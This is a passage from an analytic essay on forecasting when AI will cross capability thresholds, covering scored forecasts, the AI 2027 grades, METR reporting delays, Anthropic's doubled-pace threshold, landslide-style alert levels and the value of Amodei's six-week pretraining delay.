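The Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy, is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, so lower is better. These three medians score 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three related questions are too few to show that the forecasters are unskilled, but the forecasters did better on benchmark scores than on the thresholds that determine which safeguards a developer needs.

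Epoch AI thinks respondents got the biological forecast wrong mainly because they underestimated how much models could help non-experts. Many also doubted that AI could invent new kinds of threat. Epoch AI thinks they were right about that, but meaningful help for people with basic training was enough to reach the higher level. Respondents also forecast $16 billion in revenue for the companies, when the actual figure was $30.4 billion, and overestimated public concern about AI roughly threefold.

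### Grading AI 2027

The *AI 2027* scenario, by contrast, assumed that progress would accelerate sharply. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) concluded that progress on measurable quantities was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Most qualitative predictions were on schedule.

The individual results varied widely. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. METR's 80% time horizons were rising at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the group's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the group's published graph, which contained an error.

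The overall grade also depends on the averaging method. Grouping the predictions by subject gives 58% to 66%, while counting each one separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group prefers the lower figures because seven of the 15 separate predictions were about computing power.

A forecaster can use such a grade to stretch the rest of a schedule:

corrected date = starting date + (forecast date − starting date)/pace

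In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the 21 months between publication and the start of 2027 would become 32, so this transition would begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029.

In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the grade to between 70% and 90%. Some of the increase may have come from dropping some older predictions from the count, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. By November, Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times, a level that *AI 2027* had predicted for five months later. Even under the most aggressive version of their model, then less than three months old, the chance of reaching that level by November had been less than 4%.

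The forecasters' own dates have swung in both directions. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) records the median dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental work:

| Date of forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
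| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The year 2027 in the scenario's title was the forecasters' single most likely year. Their medians were already later when they published it, and moved later still during 2025. In November 2026, they and their colleagues put the chance of AGI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Todd finds that most people expected too little progress over the same period, but this group first decided that it had expected too much, then reversed that judgment.

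The group's grades also warrant some caution because it grades its own scenario, chooses the measures and sometimes changes them. It does publish enough detail for outsiders to recalculate the result.

### Applying the record to a new date

Suppose a forecaster expects AI to reach a threshold in 12 months. If the forecast already assumes a great deal of acceleration, as *AI 2027* did, progress at 65% of the predicted pace would stretch the wait to about 18 months, and progress at 90% would stretch it to 13. The LEAP forecasters' error suggests a correction in the other direction. If they made their time-horizon forecasts in August 2025, they expected to wait 16 months for something that took eight, so progress was twice as fast as they predicted. The same correction would shorten 12 months to six.

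But a forecaster should correct a new forecast only for mistakes it still contains. Halving the wait makes sense if the forecast averages the old trend with the faster recent one, as Todd's early forecasts did. If the forecast already uses the recent trend, halving the wait counts the same speed-up twice. With a 3.6-month doubling time, halving the wait would mean predicting that the pace will immediately double again, to a doubling time of 1.8 months.

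A hyperbolic forecast cannot be corrected just by stretching its timeline, because the feedback driving the growth may stop. It did for population, so no finite delay would correct the forecast that population would become infinite in 2026. Landslide forecasts give false alarms for a similar reason when a slope slows after the rain ends. Forecasters therefore need to give some weight to a curve on which the feedback weakens before the threshold, and more if doubling times start getting longer. For AI, the feedback could weaken because computing power for experiments runs short or because training runs cannot get any shorter.

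How large that weight should be is a matter of judgement. We can learn little about how often hyperbolas fail from the famous failures on population, because people remember a doomsday date better than a modest fit that worked. The AI record is broader, but it covers less than two years, and progress in that time was unusually fast. A forecaster who had learned only from the slow SWE-bench results of 2025 would have adjusted their 2026 forecast in the wrong direction.

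## How much warning a forecast gives

A good forecast can still come too late for anyone to use. Warning time is what is left for action after the unavoidable delays:

warning time = forecast crossing date − today − delay in measuring and reporting − time the response needs

Suppose a forecaster expects AI to cross a threshold in 12 months. New measurements take two months to reach the people who have to act, and their response takes another six. That leaves four months of warning time, which is how long they can wait before starting. If the two delays add up to more than the time until the crossing, a response that starts as soon as the measurements arrive will still finish too late.

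### Time left on a hyperbola

Rearranging the formula for the doubling time of a hyperbola gives the time left before it becomes infinite:

t_f − t = q × doubling time / ln 2

At the latest doubling time of 3.6 months, that is about 5 months if q is 1 and 16 months if q is 3. The table also gives the time until a 40-hour horizon reaches a working year (2,000 hours). The last column subtracts the two months for reporting and six months for response.

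| Curve | Months until infinite | Months until 2,000 hours | Warning time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola, q = 1 | 5.2 | 5.1 | −3 |
| Hyperbola, q = 2 | 10.4 | 8.9 | 1 |
| Hyperbola, q = 3 | 15.6 | 11.4 | 3 |
| Exponential | Never | 20.3 | 12 |

These figures treat 3.6 months as the doubling time today. If it comes from a fit to a year of models, it is the doubling time at the middle of that year, six months ago, and the time left runs from then. With q = 1, the curve would have gone to infinity almost a month ago, so q = 1 is impossible in that case. With q = 3, about ten months would remain instead of 16.

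Forecasts become more precise mainly as the event approaches, so waiting for a better one uses up warning time. At Colima, forecasts became reliable after about 80% of the build-up. If that held for AI, a build-up of 25 months would leave five months of warning, but reporting and response take eight. The build-up would have to last at least 40 months for a reliable forecast to come in time. Anyone whose response takes months therefore has to start while the forecast is still imprecise, or find a way to shorten the delays.

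### How late the measurements arrive

METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and added the result to its public chart on 8 May, five to ten weeks later. A time-horizon evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. Staff set up access, adjust the software that gives the model its tools, run about a thousand attempts, and check suspicious successes by hand. The attempts should take about a day, but equipment failures and faulty tasks often force restarts. METR also waits until a model is public before publishing its horizon. When it added Mythos Preview, it had no horizons for three other recent models (Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5).

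The Mythos result, which came after two months of waiting, was also imprecise. It gave little more than a lower limit, because only five of METR's 228 tasks lasted 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder.

If a company never releases a model, the delay before the public can see its capabilities has no end. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal system called Model 2, which it does not plan to release. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* compares it with Mythos 5. Model 2 is 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's capabilities index, or about a month of progress. The gap is much larger on CoBench, which tests whether a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's researchers have already solved. Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that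 scored 85% could replace its research staff, so Model 2 covered over a third of the distance from Mythos 5's score to that threshold. An outsider following only public releases would have missed this progress.

Leaving models out of the data can also hide a change in the trend. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone are compatible with a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change of pace. That reading is hard to defend once the internal models are included.

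Evaluators who work inside the company could remove much of this delay. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed legislation to provide for such evaluators and give them access like an employee's. But seeing results early would help outsiders only if the company let the evaluators publish them.

### Anthropic's threshold, from July to November

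The clearest example of a late warning concerns Anthropic's threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the discussion of automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found its conclusion inadequately supported. One fault was that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility of a large speed-up well before AI could do all the research. By July, Anthropic's policy included a threshold for such a speed-up.

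Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In the public version, Anthropic said the speed-up had not yet reached a factor of 2. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic was "less confident in this assessment" than before.

The private version was less definite. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low. Yet the company also wrote that an overall speed-up above two "seems plausible". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

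In the first week of November, according to Cotra, Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 5 November METR published its review of the August report. METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold by then. The next day Cotra concluded from METR's findings and the policy's wording that Anthropic had crossed it. Later that month Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on expected progress.

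If the July models had crossed the threshold, the public learned of it 16 weeks late, not counting any time needed to respond. At the latest pace, time horizons double in about that time. The delay did limited damage because the threshold is deliberately early. The danger Anthropic has most in mind, as quoted by Mowshowitz, is progress equivalent to scaling up AI by a factor of a thousand to ten billion within a year. A company that reported a more dangerous threshold equally late might have no time left to act.

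Better forecasting would not have settled whether the July models had crossed. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 around METR's estimate of 1.9. Suppose the pace began rising at the start of October 2025, its inverse fell in a straight line, and it stood at R times the old pace a year later. It then doubled 6/(1 − 1/R) months after the start:

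| Pace in October 2026 (R) | Date at which the pace doubled |
|---|---|
| 2.8 | July 2026 |
| 1.9 | Late October 2026 |
| 1.5 | April 2027 |

The disputed date and the date of METR's assessment both fall within this range. METR's figure of 1.9 is an average since October 2025, so if the pace rose steadily, it would be above 1.9 at the end of the year. Treating 1.9 as the average moves the middle date to late May. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a much smaller speed-up during the year, of only 1.15 to 1.3.

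### Alert levels on a slope

People who monitor slopes avoid some of this difficulty by basing alerts on speed. Norway's landslide service set its alerts at Veslemannen this way. It uses four colours, from green to red, and evacuates at red, as Kristensen and colleagues describe.

The speed limits can come from the same law as the forecast. *Landslide time-of-failure forecast and alert threshold assessment* (Segalini, Valletta and Carri, 2018) describes how Crosta and Agliardi did this for Ruinon, a landslide in northern Italy. They fitted Voight's law to the slope's past movement, calculated how fast the slope should be moving 30, 15 and 7 days before failure, and used those three speeds as the alert levels.

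On a slope where the speed rises from 10 to 20 mm a day in ten days, the inverse rate falls by 0.005 days per millimetre each day. With α = 2, the speed T days before failure is 1/(0.005 × T):

| Alert | Speed (mm a day) |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 6.7 |
| 15 days | 13.3 |
| 7 days | 28.6 |

After that, the monitors only have to measure the current speed. If an instrument reads 10% low, the 15-day alert comes a day and a half late. An error of the same size in the two readings behind a forecast could move the predicted failure from day 20 to day 17 or day 26, because the predicted date also depends on how quickly the speed is changing.

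Once a slope is clearly accelerating, the inverse rate still helps predict when it will collapse. Carlà and colleagues (2017) used a short and a long moving average of the measurements to find a window in which the collapse could happen. Segalini and colleagues similarly recommend treating a calculated failure time as a sign that failure is likely around then, and they advise against using the method by itself.

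Speed limits also have a weakness, because each slope needs different ones. Segalini and colleagues tried to get around this by rescaling the final 30 days of 26 historical landslides to compare them on one graph. No such collection exists for past AI runaways, so nobody can check whether a given pace of progress usually comes six months or ten years before a disaster.

### Staged alerts for AI

The Ruinon calculation does carry over to a threshold defined as a doubled pace. Let T be the number of months from the start of the acceleration until the inverse-rate line reaches zero. The pace L months before the threshold, relative to the old pace, is

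alert pace = 1/(1/2 + L/T)

If 1.9 was the pace after one year, T is about 25 months. A forecaster could then set three alerts, each with an action that is easy to undo:

| Alert | Months before threshold | Alert pace | Action | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 6 | 1.35 | Let outside evaluators test every new internal model | End the access |
| Orange | 3 | 1.6 | Limit each new model to closely monitored teams at first | Open it to all staff |
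| Red | 1 | 1.85 | Postpone the next large training run | Start the run |

Anthropic has already done something like each of these. It gave METR access to data on its unreleased models, though not to the models themselves. It first deployed Model 2 internally only in places with better controls. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that the company had postponed a training run and, as an experiment, would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. But Anthropic has not fixed in advance a measured pace at which each action starts and stops.

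The actions have to be reversible because the alerts will often be wrong. METR's estimates of the speed-up run from 1.1 to 2.9, so nobody can yet reliably tell a yellow pace from a red one. An unnecessary visit from an evaluator does little harm, but permanently closing a research programme on the same evidence would be much harder to justify.

Some responses take so long that they need to start before any alert. Anthropic plans to have completed ambitious security projects, and to be keeping and analysing logs of all critical AI development, by the time it reaches the threshold. If that work takes a year, a yellow alert comes six months too late. Better security and records are useful whenever the threshold is reached, so there is little reason to make them depend on a forecast.

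Writing the alerts down in advance also makes them harder to explain away. Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crossed one of Anthropic's thresholds but seemed harmless, the company would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. That might sometimes be the right decision, but if the company can make it after seeing the result, the alert gives outsiders no assurance that the company will act.

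### Choosing the moment to act

A median date is a poor trigger for action, since half the time the crossing comes earlier. How far into the early tail to go depends on the cost of each mistake. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of being unprepared, and p the probability that the crossing comes before an unhurried response would be ready. Acting early is better when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means when

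p > F/(F + M)

If being unprepared is nine times as bad as a false alarm, preparing is justified once the forecast probability reaches 10%. By the same reasoning, Norway's sixteen red alerts, one of which preceded the main collapse, were worthwhile if a missed collapse would have been more than fifteen times as bad as a needless evacuation.

For AI, the threshold is again 2,000 hours. Repeating the earlier calculation that combined 27 cases, with starting horizons of 20, 40 or 80 hours but the same doubling times, curves and probabilities, gives a median of 20 months. The last column subtracts eight months for reporting and response.

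| Cost of being unprepared, relative to a false alarm | Trigger probability | Months until the probability is reached | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20 | In 12 months |
| 3 | 25% | 16 | In 8 months |
| 9 | 10% | 14 | In 6 months |
| 19 | 5% | 13 | In 5 months |
| 99 | 1% | 11 | In 3 months |

The dates bunch together at the bottom of the table because none of the 27 combinations crosses the threshold in less than 11 months. This is a limit of the calculation, and the real range of crossing dates may extend earlier. Adding, with a 5% weight, a hyperbola with q = 1 that crosses in about five months barely changes the first three rows, but it moves the latest start in the fourth row from five months ahead to three months ago.

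Someone who regards a missed threshold as twenty times worse than a false alarm therefore has to decide whether to give that hyperbola a probability of 4% or 6%. No benchmark can currently settle this. It is more practical to lower F, by choosing actions that are easy to reverse, or to shorten the eight months. Cutting the reporting delay from two months to two weeks moves every date in the last column six weeks later.

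### What six weeks buys

Developers can also try to postpone crossing a threshold. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was meant to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. No incident prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

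The AI Futures Project's median estimate was that Anthropic's six-week delay would make dangerous capabilities arrive two to three days later, a gain of 5% to 7% of the delay (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). A gain this small is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, which lets the postponed run start with better methods, and because its competitors keep training. At the same rate, gaining one month would take a delay of 14 to 21 months, though a longer delay, or one that several companies shared, might well be more effective per week.

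The six-week delay gives staff who are securing the next model's weights six more weeks of warning time, because training begins six weeks later whatever competitors do. For a threshold that any developer might cross, the delay adds two or three days.

A slowdown across the whole industry would add more warning time. If every developer worked at half the pace, the time left on any of the curves would double. With q = 1, the time until 2,000 hours would increase from five months to ten, and a warning time of minus three months would become plus two.

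Whether that is enough warning depends on what response is needed. Lifland reads Amodei as believing that the right choices could make the risk very small without much international coordination. Lifland and colleagues doubt that developers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI helping on the research. They think many years of slowdown are necessary, which would probably require an agreement with China, and they want AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate. Amodei considers stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable. If Lifland is right that the slowdown must last many years, the warning time to 2,000 hours is negative even on the exponential trend, because the response would take longer than the 20 months available.

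### When the forecast changes the result

AI developers read the forecasts and can change what they do, whereas forecasting a landslide does not affect how the hillside moves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, written in September, Amodei (2026) gives the faster progress since about the summer as a main reason for calling for a slowdown, and the November delay followed.

A forecast can also push developers to go faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing as a plan to use AI to build better AI, because the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. On this reading, Anthropic would not slow the frontier by itself. Five weeks later it announced that it had unilaterally postponed a training run, so documents written for investors are an imperfect guide to how a developer will react. But a company that believes a runaway is a year away, and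 that the winner will keep its lead, has a strong reason to hurry.

Forecasts are harder to score when developers respond to them. If a forecaster predicts that a threshold will be crossed in May 2027, and developers respond by halting work for two months, a crossing in July confirms the forecast. Without a record of the halt, the forecast looks two months off, and the next one will wrongly allow for slower progress. Forecasters should therefore state what they assume developers will do, publish a date based on that assumption, and log every later delay, pause or extra burst of spending.
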